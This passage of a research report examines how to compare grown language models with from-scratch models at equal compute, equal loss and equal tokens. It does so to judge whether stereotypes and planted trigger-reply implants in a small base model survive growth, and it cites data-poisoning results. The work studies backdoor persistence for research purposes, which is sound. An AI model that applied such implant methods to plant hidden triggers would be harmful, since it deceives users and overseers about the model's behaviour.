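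Early data can also affect later learning after the behaviour it taught has gone. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured this by training pairs of networks of the same size. One network trained first on the target data, and the other trained first on different data. Both then trained mainly on the target data. The measure is the difference in their final error:

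Δ(N) = error with other data first − error with target data first.

A positive value means that the early data did lasting harm. In small image classifiers, the early data were real images with random labels. The networks trained on these for 30,000 updates and then for 120,000 more, three-quarters of them on correctly labelled images. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained clearly less accurate than those that had not. The gap shrank sharply as the networks became wider, and nearly vanished in the widest. The harm persisted in the narrow networks even though, by the end of training, the networks no longer reproduced most of the random labels.

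If this holds for language models, the base model's early data could affect the grown model in ways that a two-stage model would not reproduce. The base model is small when it trains on the implant, and its weights may adapt to that data in ways that are hard to undo. A two-stage model that seems unaffected by the implant would then be poor evidence that the grown model is unaffected.

The language-model results are less clear. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or one other kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three-quarters of the updates used English and the rest used the other text. At all three sizes, models that started with the other text ended with higher English loss than models that started with English. Harwani and Zheng argue that the effect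 persisted because the larger models also got more data, which kept them short of capacity.

But the paired models differed in how much English they trained on, as well as when. Those that started with English used it in 87.5 per cent of their updates, and the others in 37.5 per cent. At 1 billion parameters, that is 75,250 English updates against 32,250. Less training on English could account for part of the gap. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, which would make the difference less important. Yet the largest model trained on about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, compared with 2.9 for the smallest, so it was probably not short of capacity. Unequal training is less of a concern in the image experiments, because the networks that started with random labels still had 90,000 updates on the target data, against 120,000 for the others.

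### A grown and a from-scratch model after the same fine-tuning

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (Süalp and Rezaei, 2025) contains the closest published comparison of a social bias in grown and from-scratch language models. It uses two existing 7-billion-parameter models by Du and colleagues. They made the grown model by training a base model on 10 billion tokens, stacking it by a factor of 4, and training the result on about 300 billion more. They trained the other model, which has the same architecture, from random weights on about 300 billion tokens of the same corpus.

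Süalp and Rezaei then fine-tuned both models on three tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying to emotional statements with empathy, and writing a question that a given passage answers. After each task, they tested the models on several benchmarks, including the English version of CrowS-Pairs. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, such as a claim that women cannot drive and the same claim about men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50 per cent is neutral.

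| Stereotype score (%) | Before fine-tuning | After simplification | After empathetic replies | After question writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 63.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Grown model | 60.7 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 61.3 |

The from-scratch model's score fell by 7.6 points, almost all of it after the first task, while the grown model's rose by 0.6. These results do not establish that the grown model had inherited a more deeply rooted stereotype from its base.

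With only one model of each kind, the difference could have come from chance in training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models trained with different random seeds. Average scores on a test of gender bias varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the choice of run made no difference. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between runs. *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (2021) predicts that CrowS-Pairs scores will vary more between seeds than scores on StereoSet, a similar benchmark, because CrowS-Pairs has fewer examples in more categories and its scoring method is more sensitive to poorly calibrated probabilities.

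Fine-tuning also adds variation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different seeds sometimes had a bias score near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over the seeds were more stable. The studies of pretraining seeds used older and smaller models, so the variation may be different at 7 billion parameters, but a single run of each kind isn't enough to measure it.

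Chance in the choice of test sentences is a less likely explanation. The original CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, according to *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023). With that many pairs, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The changes in the two models differ by 8.2 points, roughly three times the standard error of that difference. However, the pairs may not measure stereotypes well. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites an earlier review that judged only 3 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs examples admissible.

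The from-scratch model also started 2.7 points further from neutral, so it had more room to fall. This cannot be the whole explanation, because it ended well below the grown model. The grown model also had a lower loss before fine-tuning. Du and colleagues stopped their training runs before completing the planned reduction in learning rate, to free the hardware for more urgent work. If the two models stopped at different points in that schedule, fine-tuning might have changed them by different amounts.

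The grown model's stereotype was also less stable than its average score suggests. During fine-tuning, its bias got worse for religion and sexual orientation but improved for physical appearance, and these changes partly cancelled out. A deeply rooted stereotype would be more likely to stay steady within each category. In the from-scratch model, bias fell in every category. However, Süalp and Rezaei report overfitting in the first two tasks, for which they used a constant learning rate, and the from-scratch model's large fall in bias came after the first task.

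Part of the result could be explained by the grown model being more resistant to fine-tuning in general, rather than by an inherited stereotype. Its reading comprehension score also fell less, from 36.7 to 33.7 per cent, while the from-scratch model's fell from 37.1 to 31.4. But its general knowledge score changed more, rising by 1.8 points compared with 0.8, so it was not simply harder to fine-tune.

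Süalp and Rezaei did not test the small base model. If it had scored close to 50 per cent, it would have had little overall stereotype to pass on. Even a score of 61 would not show inheritance, because the from-scratch model, which had no base, scored 63.4 before fine-tuning. The from-scratch model is close to an added-data model, and its score shows that a model of this size can learn this level of stereotype from the corpus. The grown model's initial score of 60.7 can therefore be explained without inheritance.

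The different responses to fine-tuning remain unexplained. Finding the cause would require fine-tuning several grown clean models on the same three tasks. Growth would be the likely reason if their scores stayed steady, but the stereotype in the base would be the better explanation if their scores fell as the from-scratch model's did.

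## How should models be compared at equal compute?

An added-data model takes less total compute than a grown model, because the grown model's total also includes training its base. Developers usually have a fixed compute budget, so to choose between growing a model and training one from scratch, they need to compare models that used the same total compute.

### Counting operations

Training a dense transformer takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. A model with N parameters that trains on T tokens therefore costs

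C ≈ 6NT.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation for dense models because every parameter outside the embedding table processes every token, and matrix multiplications account for most of the cost. A grown model trains in two stages, so its total cost is

C = 6nd + 6ND.

In the running example, training the base model takes 6 × (0.25 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training after growth takes another 1.2 × 10²⁰, for a total of 1.35 × 10²⁰. A model with 1 billion parameters uses 6 × 10⁹ operations per token, so a from-scratch model of the final size can train on 22.5 billion tokens with the same compute.

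We can get this number more directly by substituting n = N/g, which makes the total compute 6N(D + d/g). Each base token takes 1/g as much compute as a token after growth, so the from-scratch model gets D + d/g tokens, which here is 20 + 10/4 = 22.5 billion.

| Model | Tokens at 250M parameters | Tokens at 1B parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown model, including its base | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.35 × 10²⁰ |
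| From scratch, equal total compute | 0 | 22.5 billion | 1.35 × 10²⁰ |
| From scratch, equal compute after growth | 0 | 20 billion | 1.20 × 10²⁰ |
| From scratch, equal total tokens | 0 | 30 billion | 1.80 × 10²⁰ |

The approximation leaves out several computations. N usually excludes the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, this layer has about 33 million weights. Stacking does not enlarge it, so including it would add 13 per cent to the base model's compute but only 3 per cent to the grown model's. This would raise the from-scratch model's allowance from 22.5 to 22.7 billion tokens.

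The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which increases with the length of the text. Stacking four copies of the base model multiplies this work by four, like most of the other computation, so the d/g conversion still holds. Width growth is different because the width operator of Shen and colleagues doubles the model's width and roughly quadruples its parameters, but only doubles this work.

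Published totals can therefore differ from the formula's result. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations, while Du and colleagues report 8 × 10²⁰ for their comparison at that size. The difference matters little as long as researchers count operations the same way for both models.

Equal operations do not guarantee equal training time either. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the formula instead of measured processor time so that differences in implementation do not affect its comparisons. But those differences can be large, especially for a mixture of experts. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared a dense model with a mixture of experts that used the same number of parameters per token. The mixture of experts matched the dense model's final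 performance with about a third of the operations but about half the training time, because it processed 23,600 tokens per second on each processor, compared with 37,500 for the dense model.

For a mixture of experts, N in the compute formula should count only the parameters that process each token, so the growth factor in total parameters no longer gives the right conversion between tokens before and after growth. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) grew a model from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters, but the number active for each token rose only from 700 million to 1 billion. Each token before growth therefore took about 0.7 times as much compute as a token after growth, rather than the half implied by the total parameter counts.

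### The speed-ups that Du and colleagues measured

Du and colleagues include the base model's training compute in all their comparisons. With a growth factor of 4, they count 10 billion base tokens as 2.5 billion full-size tokens. A grown model that trains on 97.5 billion additional tokens then uses as much total compute as a from-scratch model that trains on 100 billion, although the grown model and its base have processed 107.5 billion tokens between them.

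The same mismatch is larger in the running example, where the grown model and its base together process 30 billion tokens and the from-scratch model processes 22.5 billion. Growing therefore gives a third more exposure to a stereotype that occurs throughout the text, for the same compute. But a third of the total exposure comes while the model is small and may learn less from it.

To measure how much compute growth saves, Du and colleagues train both models to the same loss and calculate

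speed-up = (operations from scratch / operations with growth) − 1.

In one paper, a 7-billion-parameter grown model needed 194 billion tokens, while training from scratch needed 300 billion. That is a speed-up of 54.6 per cent (300/194 − 1), or a compute saving of about 35 per cent. Under the paper's accounting, the 194 billion should include the 2.5 billion for the base model, which leaves about 191.5 billion tokens of training after growth. Shen and colleagues report savings of up to 22 per cent, equivalent to a speed-up of up to 28 per cent.

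The speed-up also depends on when in training researchers compare the models. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it rose from 40.8 per cent at 160 billion tokens to 55.3 per cent at 220 billion. For a pair of 410-million-parameter models, it fell from 53.1 per cent at 400 billion tokens to 31.0 per cent at 700 billion.

The choice of growth operator makes an even larger difference. Du and colleagues grew 400-million-parameter base models to 1.1 billion parameters with four types of operator, each of which could add layers or widen them. They measured speed-up against a model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

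| Source of the new weights | Adding layers | Widening layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or split from existing weights | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| Calculated from existing weights by a learned rule | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Partly set to zero | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random, with their effect masked at first | −25.7% | −13.8% |

A negative value means that the grown model needed more operations than a model trained from scratch to reach the same loss. At −25.7 per cent, it needed about 35 per cent more. Du and colleagues suggest that this operator did badly because they applied it in one large growth step, whereas its inventors designed it for many small ones.

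These results also show that a speed-up is poor evidence of inheritance. The operators in the last two rows preserve the base model's function, and therefore its traits, yet three of their four versions were slower than training from scratch. Stacking was the fastest, even though it does not preserve the function and can disturb those traits.

### When the base model already exists

A developer who plans both stages from the beginning has to train the base model and should count that compute. If a developer already has a suitable base model, that compute has been spent, so only the 6ND operations still to come affect the decision. In the running example, leaving out the base model's compute reduces the from-scratch model's budget only from 22.5 to 20 billion tokens. But if the base model had trained on 2 trillion tokens, the reduction would be 500 billion tokens.

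Wang and colleagues grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, and compared it with training from scratch in two ways. When the from-scratch model received only as much compute as the grown model used after growth, the grown model's average accuracy was 10.6 per cent higher. When total compute was equal, including the compute used to train the base model, growth was only comparable to training from scratch or slightly better. Much of the apparent advantage of growth can therefore come from not counting the base model's compute.

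Starting from a trained base model can give only a temporary advantage, even when the compute used to train that base is not counted. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a dense model with about 1 billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of eight experts, two of which process each token. They trained the result on another 610 billion tokens and compared it with a mixture of experts of the same design trained from random weights. The upcycled model was better at first, but the from-scratch model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion.

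The upcycled model looks much worse if the comparison also counts the compute used to train its base model. The from-scratch model caught up after 500 billion tokens, when the upcycled model had trained on the same number plus the 2 trillion used for the base model. Each token takes more compute in the mixture of experts than in the base model because it passes through two experts instead of one original block, but less than twice as much because the rest of the model is unchanged. The from-scratch model therefore reached the same performance with between a fifth and a third of the upcycled model's total compute.

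Muennighoff and colleagues put the catch-up point at 25 per cent of the dense model's compute budget, but that figure is a ratio of token counts, so it slightly understates the compute the from-scratch model needed. In the original work on sparse upcycling, Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that the advantage of upcycling lasted for up to 120 per cent of the dense model's budget, though they used a different kind of transformer and assigned tokens to experts differently. The dense model in the newer test had also trained on about 1,500 tokens per parameter, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that its weights were already so well suited to a dense model that they had little room to change further.

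Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a pattern that would explain this. They fitted the loss after the second stage of training with the equation

L = A · d^(−α₁) · D^(−α₂ + α₃ log d) + E,

where A, E and the three α values are positive constants. As d increases, the second factor falls and gives the grown model a better start. But the exponent on D moves closer to zero, so each further token reduces the loss by less. A from-scratch model starts with a higher loss but improves faster and may eventually overtake the grown one. Liew and Kato use their equation to estimate when it is better to train from scratch. They tested stacking and width growth as well as continued training, but the models were small, such as one that grew from 100 million to 200 million parameters.

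This fits with another result from Wang and colleagues, who found that training the base model more made the grown model more accurate when compute after growth was fixed. As training after growth gets longer, a good start matters less and a slow rate of improvement matters more.

The length of the second stage also led the developers of Olmo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, to decide against upcycling. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain that, with one fixed budget for both stages, any compute spent on a dense model is no longer available for the mixture of experts they want to build. They also plan to train for much longer than the 500 billion tokens over which the upcycled model led in the OLMoE test. Because they rely on that earlier test, their decision is not independent evidence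 against upcycling. They say upcycling may still be attractive to developers who have a compatible dense model and plan a short second stage.

### What equal compute shows about a trait

*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares models that continue from general-language training with models trained from scratch. It matches them on tokens to measure data efficiency and on compute to measure compute efficiency. Similarly, comparing a grown model with a from-scratch model at equal compute shows which method produces more of a trait for the same compute.

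Suppose the from-scratch model in the running example scores 68 on the stereotype test after 22.5 billion tokens, while the grown model scores 72. For the same budget of 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations, the grown model is 4 points more stereotyped. A developer choosing between the two methods can use this result without knowing what caused the difference.

Only 3 points of the 4-point difference between the two models are inherited, measured against the grown clean model's score of 69. The full difference does not measure inheritance, because the two models also differ in growth, in how much text they processed and probably in loss.

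An equal score would not rule out inheritance either. If both models scored 72, the from-scratch model might have learned the whole stereotype from its training text, while the grown model might have inherited part of it from its base model.

When the trigger is arbitrary, a from-scratch model that never gives the planted reply is good evidence of inheritance. Matching compute does not strengthen this evidence, which would be just as good if the model had trained on 20 or 30 billion tokens instead of 22.5 billion.

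Matching compute can make inheritance harder to study. A two-stage model repeats the grown model's whole history at full size, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, a third more than the grown model. To equalize compute, researchers would have to cut 7.5 billion of the two-stage model's 30 billion training tokens. If they shortened the first stage without changing its mixture of documents, the model would train on only a quarter of the dialogues that implant the reply. If they shortened the second stage, the model would have 12.5 billion tokens in which to forget the reply instead of 20 billion. Keeping all the dialogues and cutting only ordinary text from the first stage would do less harm, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of implanted documents matters more than their share of the data, but it is better to accept the extra compute.

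The ungrown pair raises the opposite problem. A 250-million-parameter model uses a quarter as much compute per token, so matching the compute of the grown model's second stage would require 80 billion added tokens. The ungrown model would then train on four times as much added text and have more opportunity to lose the trait. Its lower score could make it seem that growth preserves the trait. Both pairs should therefore get the same added tokens, even though the grown pair uses more compute.

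A fixed total budget also makes it hard to study the effect of longer base training. With 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations and a growth factor of 4, increasing the base model's training (d) from 10 to 50 billion tokens reduces the grown model's training (D) from 20 to 10 billion. The base model may learn the trait more firmly, but the grown model has half as much training in which to lose it. If more of the trait survives, either change could be the reason.

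The scores of a grown implanted model and its grown clean counterpart can be compared without any such adjustment. Both models have the same size and token count at each stage, so each uses 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations.

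## How should models be compared at equal loss?

Growth usually gives a model a head start, so a grown model tends to have lower held-out loss than a control trained with the same number of tokens or the same compute. Many traits become stronger as loss falls, because a model that predicts text better also reproduces more of the text's associations.

In the running example, the grown model scores 72 on the stereotype test, and a from-scratch model with the same total compute scores 68. Suppose their held-out losses are 2.46 and 2.50. Some of the 4-point gap may come from this difference in loss. To find out how much, researchers can compare the models at a point where their losses are equal.

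### The matching procedure

The first step is to choose held-out text without trait material. If the text included dialogues with the nonsense phrase, the trait itself would lower an implanted model's loss, and matching on that loss would cancel part of what the researchers want to measure. For the stereotype, they should leave out passages that link people of either gender to occupations. Both models also need the same tokenizer, because loss per token depends on how the text is divided.

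The researchers then save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and finish the learning-rate schedule from each one. Loss drops noticeably when the learning rate falls at the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of one run would look worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Liew and Kato made this practical by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it to a tenth of its peak over roughly the last 10 per cent. With such a schedule, researchers who want a finished model at 20 billion tokens can start from the checkpoint at 18 billion and lower the learning rate over the last 2 billion, while the main run continues at the full rate. They should do this for both models and measure the loss and the trait only at the end of each branch.

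The last step is interpolation. Suppose the from-scratch model gives these results, again invented:

| Tokens | Held-out loss | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.52 | 67 |
| 22.5 billion | 2.50 | 68 |
| 30 billion | 2.44 | 71 |

The grown model's loss of 2.46 is two-thirds of the way from 2.50 to 2.44, so the matched score is 68 + ⅔ × 3 = 70. The from-scratch model would reach a loss of 2.46 after about 27.5 billion tokens. At equal loss, the gap between the models is 2 points instead of 4.

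Task scores can be unstable during training, so two neighbouring checkpoints are a weak basis for this calculation. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examines this problem in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Fitting a line through many checkpoints is safer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes testing every 20,000 steps from step 120,000 onwards and fitting a straight line to the scores as a function of log perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss. Researchers can then compare two models' lines at any loss that both models reached, but outside that range at least one line is an extrapolation.

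### How the lead in loss can change sign

Which model is ahead can change during training. Liew and Kato based their equation for two-stage training on more than 450 experiments. In some, they continued training a base model on code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged it by stacking or widening and trained it further on the same web text. The equation that fitted best was the one already introduced:

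L(d, D) = A · d^(−α₁) · D^(−α₂ + α₃ log d) + E.

Here L is the held-out loss at the end of the second stage, and d and D are the numbers of base and added tokens. E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted, since no model can predict text perfectly, and A scales the loss above E. The constants α₁ and α₂ determine how quickly base and added tokens lower the loss, and α₃ determines how strongly longer base training slows the gain from added tokens. The logarithm is natural.

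The α₃ term matters most here. When Liew and Kato doubled the size of a 100-million-parameter base model by stacking, the equation predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 0.0028, compared with 0.0078 without the α₃ term. The fitted value of α₃ was 0.017, so training the base on ten times as many tokens moves the exponent on D about 0.04 closer to zero (0.017 × ln 10). If the exponent were −0.20 for the shorter-trained base and −0.16 for the longer-trained one, doubling the added tokens would remove 13 per cent of the loss above E for the first and 10.5 per cent for the second.

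Collecting the terms that contain d shows where this leads:

L(d, D) = A · D^(−α₂) · d^(−α₁ + α₃ log D) + E.

As long as log D is smaller than α₁/α₃, the exponent on d is negative and a longer-trained base gives a lower loss. At D = e^(α₁/α₃), the exponent is zero and all bases give the same loss after growth. Beyond that point, the equation predicts that longer base training raises the loss. The point can't be located reliably, because Liew and Kato give the coefficients for stacking across several model sizes to three decimals, and the rounding alone allows anything from about 50 billion to more than 1,000 trillion tokens.

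A different crossing did appear in their experiments. They stacked 500-million-parameter base models to make 1-billion-parameter models, then compared these with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on as many tokens as the grown models received after growth. The grown models had lower loss early on, however long their base models had trained. Their improvement then slowed, and the from-scratch model eventually overtook them. The crossing would come earlier if the comparison also counted the tokens used to train the base models.

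Liew and Kato extrapolate that, at 100 billion parameters, training from scratch catches up with a grown model at about 13 trillion tokens if both of the grown model's training stages are that long. This estimate is very uncertain because the largest model in their fit had only about 1 billion parameters.

The same reversal can happen without growth. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter models, each on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a checkpoint already trained on many languages. In all eight languages they plotted, the models that started from the checkpoint led at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

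When the loss curves of a grown model and a from-scratch model cross, the difference between them in a trait can also reverse, which can be misleading. If the stereotype grows stronger with general ability, the grown model will show more of it than the from-scratch model before the crossing and less afterwards, even if it inherited none. A team that stopped early would report inheritance, and one that stopped late might report that growth suppresses stereotypes.

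### Noise at extreme token counts

Liew and Kato also looked for the crossing that their equation predicts among grown models with different bases. They stacked 15-million-parameter models to twice their size and trained them on up to 27.7 billion added tokens, more than 1,800 per base parameter. To estimate the noise, they repeated the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls, with three random seeds.

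At 27.7 billion added tokens, the losses for four lengths of base training lay between 3.051 and 3.056, a range smaller than the estimated error of 0.0057. At 9.2 billion added tokens, the model with the shortest base training had a slightly lower loss than the one with the longest, as expected after a crossing, but at 27.7 billion the order was reversed. Liew and Kato draw no firm conclusion from these results.

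The results were clearer for the models grown from 500 million to 1 billion parameters. At 148 billion added tokens, the model whose base had trained on 74 billion tokens had a loss 0.0083 lower than the one whose base had trained on 9 billion. At 258 billion, the difference was 0.0043, with an estimated error of 0.0012 to 0.0016. The loss curves had moved closer together, as the equation predicts, but had not crossed.

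Noise of this size complicates loss matching. In one of the small models, the measured loss did not fall between 18.5 and 27.7 billion added tokens. Every checkpoint in that range would match another model at that loss equally well, although the trait might have changed a great deal from the first checkpoint to the last. Researchers should choose a common loss at which both curves are still clearly falling, and carry the error in the loss through to the matched trait score.

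### How matching can make a trait seem persistent

Models compared at equal loss can differ in how much training they have had. The model that learns faster reaches the common loss after fewer tokens, so its trait has had less time to fade.

In another invented case, the nonsense phrase triggers the planted reply in 80 of 100 prompts, both in the implanted model immediately after growth and in its ungrown counterpart. The researchers continue training both models, and the rate halves in each with every 10 billion added tokens. The grown model reaches a loss of 2.70 after 5 billion tokens, while the ungrown one needs 20 billion. At that loss, the grown model still gives the reply to 57 prompts and the ungrown one to 20. This gap comes from the ungrown model's longer training, though it could be mistaken for evidence that growth protected the trait. After 20 billion tokens each, both models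 would give the reply to 20 prompts.

If the added text teaches the trait, the bias is reversed and the comparison understates inheritance, because the faster model has seen less of that text when the losses match. This may be why the loss-matched gap in the stereotype example was only 2 points, while the comparison with the grown clean model put the inherited part at 3.

Loss is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the treatment under study (here, growth) affects it. Selecting on such a variable is a well-known way to bias a comparison. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of estimating the effect of education on wages from data on employed people, who are already a selected group because education affects who has a job. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example. If a treatment keeps more weak patients alive, the treated survivors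 will be frailer on average than those in the control group, so comparing survivors can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

Even when treatment is randomly assigned, conditioning on a variable that the treatment affects can produce an association between treatment and outcome when the treatment changes no one's outcome, according to *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026). *Post-treatment problems* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error, and both apply to grown models. First, conditioning blocks the part of the effect that works through the variable. If growth lowers the loss and a lower loss strengthens the stereotype, matching on loss hides that part of growth's effect. Second, conditioning makes the treatment correlate with the variable's other causes. The number of added tokens also affects loss, so among models with a loss of 2.70,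 the grown ones are those with fewer added tokens.

A comparison at equal loss keeps its causal meaning if the treatment doesn't change the loss. This is nearly true of the grown implanted model and its grown clean counterpart, whose losses should be almost equal without matching if the implant is small. If the losses differ, the implant has changed more than the trait, and researchers should report the difference instead of stopping one model early to remove it.

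Matching on loss still answers the narrower question of whether two models differ by more than their losses would predict. In the invented stereotype example, half of the 4-point gap disappears at equal loss, so faster convergence could account for about that much. No published experiment appears to have measured how much bias matching introduces for a trait in a grown model.

### Equal loss with unequal behaviour

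Two models can match on loss as closely as anyone can measure and still differ greatly in a rare trait such as gender bias, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer, and both genders are equally common in the held-out text. A neutral model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5, so its loss on these tokens is 0.693. A biased model that gives the stereotyped pronoun a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.780 on them. Averaged over the whole text, the difference is less than 0.00001, which is less than a hundredth of the noise that Liew and Kato estimated for their 1-billion-parameter models.

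Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, that models with almost the same loss can differ more in other ways. They generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models close to it. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict grammatical categories from each model's internal representations. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off. In a third comparison, they trained two models of the same size, one with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on such tests. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but on one test the ordinary model scored 49.2 per cent and the other scored 42.3 per cent.

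At the lowest possible loss, all models make the same predictions on the text they were built to model, so they can differ only in their internal representations and in how they respond to other text or to fine-tuning. Models trained on real text stay well above that minimum, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Two such models can have the same average loss while each predicts some tokens better than the other, which leaves more room for differences in their ordinary behaviour.

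The reasoning gains that Kapl and colleagues found in grown models are one such difference. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) had already plotted task scores against loss throughout training in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, the paper that introduced MIDAS. At 8 billion parameters, their grown and conventional models ended with losses of 1.844 and 1.841, but the grown model scored 43.1 per cent on maths word problems and the conventional one 34.9 per cent. Their scores on questions they had to answer from memory were almost equal, at 21.8 and 21.1 per cent. At 1 billion parameters, the relationship between memory scores and loss was nearly the same for both kinds of model throughout training.

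Loss may therefore be a good measure for comparing models on traits that depend on memorised facts, but a poor one for traits that depend on using the context. It is unclear which group an occupational stereotype belongs to, because a model could recall the association between a job and a gender directly, or draw on it when the context leaves a person's gender open.

Models with similar losses can also respond differently to later training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*) fine-tuned models that had been trained with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Among 1-billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. If researchers use different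 weight decay for a grown and a from-scratch model, they may mistake its effect on fine-tuning for an effect of growth.

There is also evidence that most of a model's behaviour follows a common course. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Models of different designs also passed through similar phases in the same order. This makes it reasonable to treat loss as a rough measure of progress. But a planted reply or a modest bias could easily fall within the unexplained variation, so two models at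 the same stage may not share a particular trait.

### Plotting a trait against tokens, compute and loss

Since each way of matching has its own bias, researchers should plot the trait against added tokens, total compute and held-out loss, using the same finished checkpoints for all three plots. Total compute should include the base model's training. When the plots support different conclusions, the pattern of differences helps identify the cause. The table compares the grown model's trait score with that of the model in the first column.

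| Compared with | At equal added tokens | At equal compute | At equal loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model, stereotype | Higher | Higher | Equal | Faster convergence is sufficient |
| From-scratch model, stereotype | Higher | Higher | Higher | Inheritance or an effect of growth, perhaps with faster convergence |
| From-scratch model, stereotype | Lower | Lower | Equal | The from-scratch model has overtaken the grown one in loss |
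| Ungrown implanted model, trigger | Equal | Higher | Higher | The grown model has had fewer added tokens in which to forget |

The result in the first row does not rule out inheritance, for the same reason that equal scores at equal compute do not. The result in the second row cannot distinguish inheritance from an effect of growth. In both cases, researchers need a comparison with the grown clean model to determine whether inheritance occurred.

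For a trigger, researchers should give the most weight to the plot against added tokens. For a stereotype that becomes stronger with general ability, the plot against loss is more informative, as long as researchers also state how many tokens each model needed to reach the common loss. In the stereotype example, the grown model needed 20 billion tokens after growth, and the model trained from scratch needed about 27.5 billion.

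## How can growth factor and added tokens be varied separately?

The grown model in the running example has a growth factor of 4, and its developers may want to know whether the planted reply would have lasted better at 2 or 8. Testing this requires changing the growth factor (g) without changing the number of added tokens (D), because added tokens can erode a trait in a model of any size. The usual ways of planning a training run change g and D together.

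### How budgets and ratios tie the two together

Suppose the developers keep the same base model and the total budget of 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the base takes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ of these, which leaves 1.2 × 10²⁰ for training after growth. At 6 operations per parameter per token,

D = 1.2 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 250 million × g) = 80 billion / g.

Doubling the growth factor therefore halves the added tokens. If the developers instead fix the number of added tokens per parameter, for instance at the running example's 20, doubling the growth factor doubles the added tokens.

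Suppose that growth has no effect on the planted reply. At first, every grown model gives this reply to 80 of 100 prompts, and the rate halves with every 10 billion added tokens.

| Growth factor | Added tokens, fixed budget | Planted replies | Added tokens, fixed ratio | Planted replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 billion | 5 | 10 billion | 40 |
| 4 | 20 billion | 20 | 20 billion | 20 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 40 | 40 billion | 5 |

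Growth seems to protect the reply when the budget is fixed but destroy it when the ratio is fixed. Both series pair each growth factor with only one number of added tokens, so researchers can't correct either series afterwards without assuming how fast the reply fades.

Published growth experiments contain similar links between growth factor and added tokens, for good reasons related to compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that send each token through a central block of layers several times, and grew them by raising the number of passes partway through training. One experiment grew models from two passes to three, four, six or eight within a run of 1 billion tokens, and kept compute equal by growing later when the target was higher. Going from two passes to eight adds three times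 as many passes as going from two to four, so the model could use them for only about a third as many tokens. An eight-pass model would have had less time to lose a trait from its base than a four-pass model, and its base would have had longer to learn the trait. Equal compute was the right comparison for Chen and colleagues, who wanted to find the target that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute (it was four passes).

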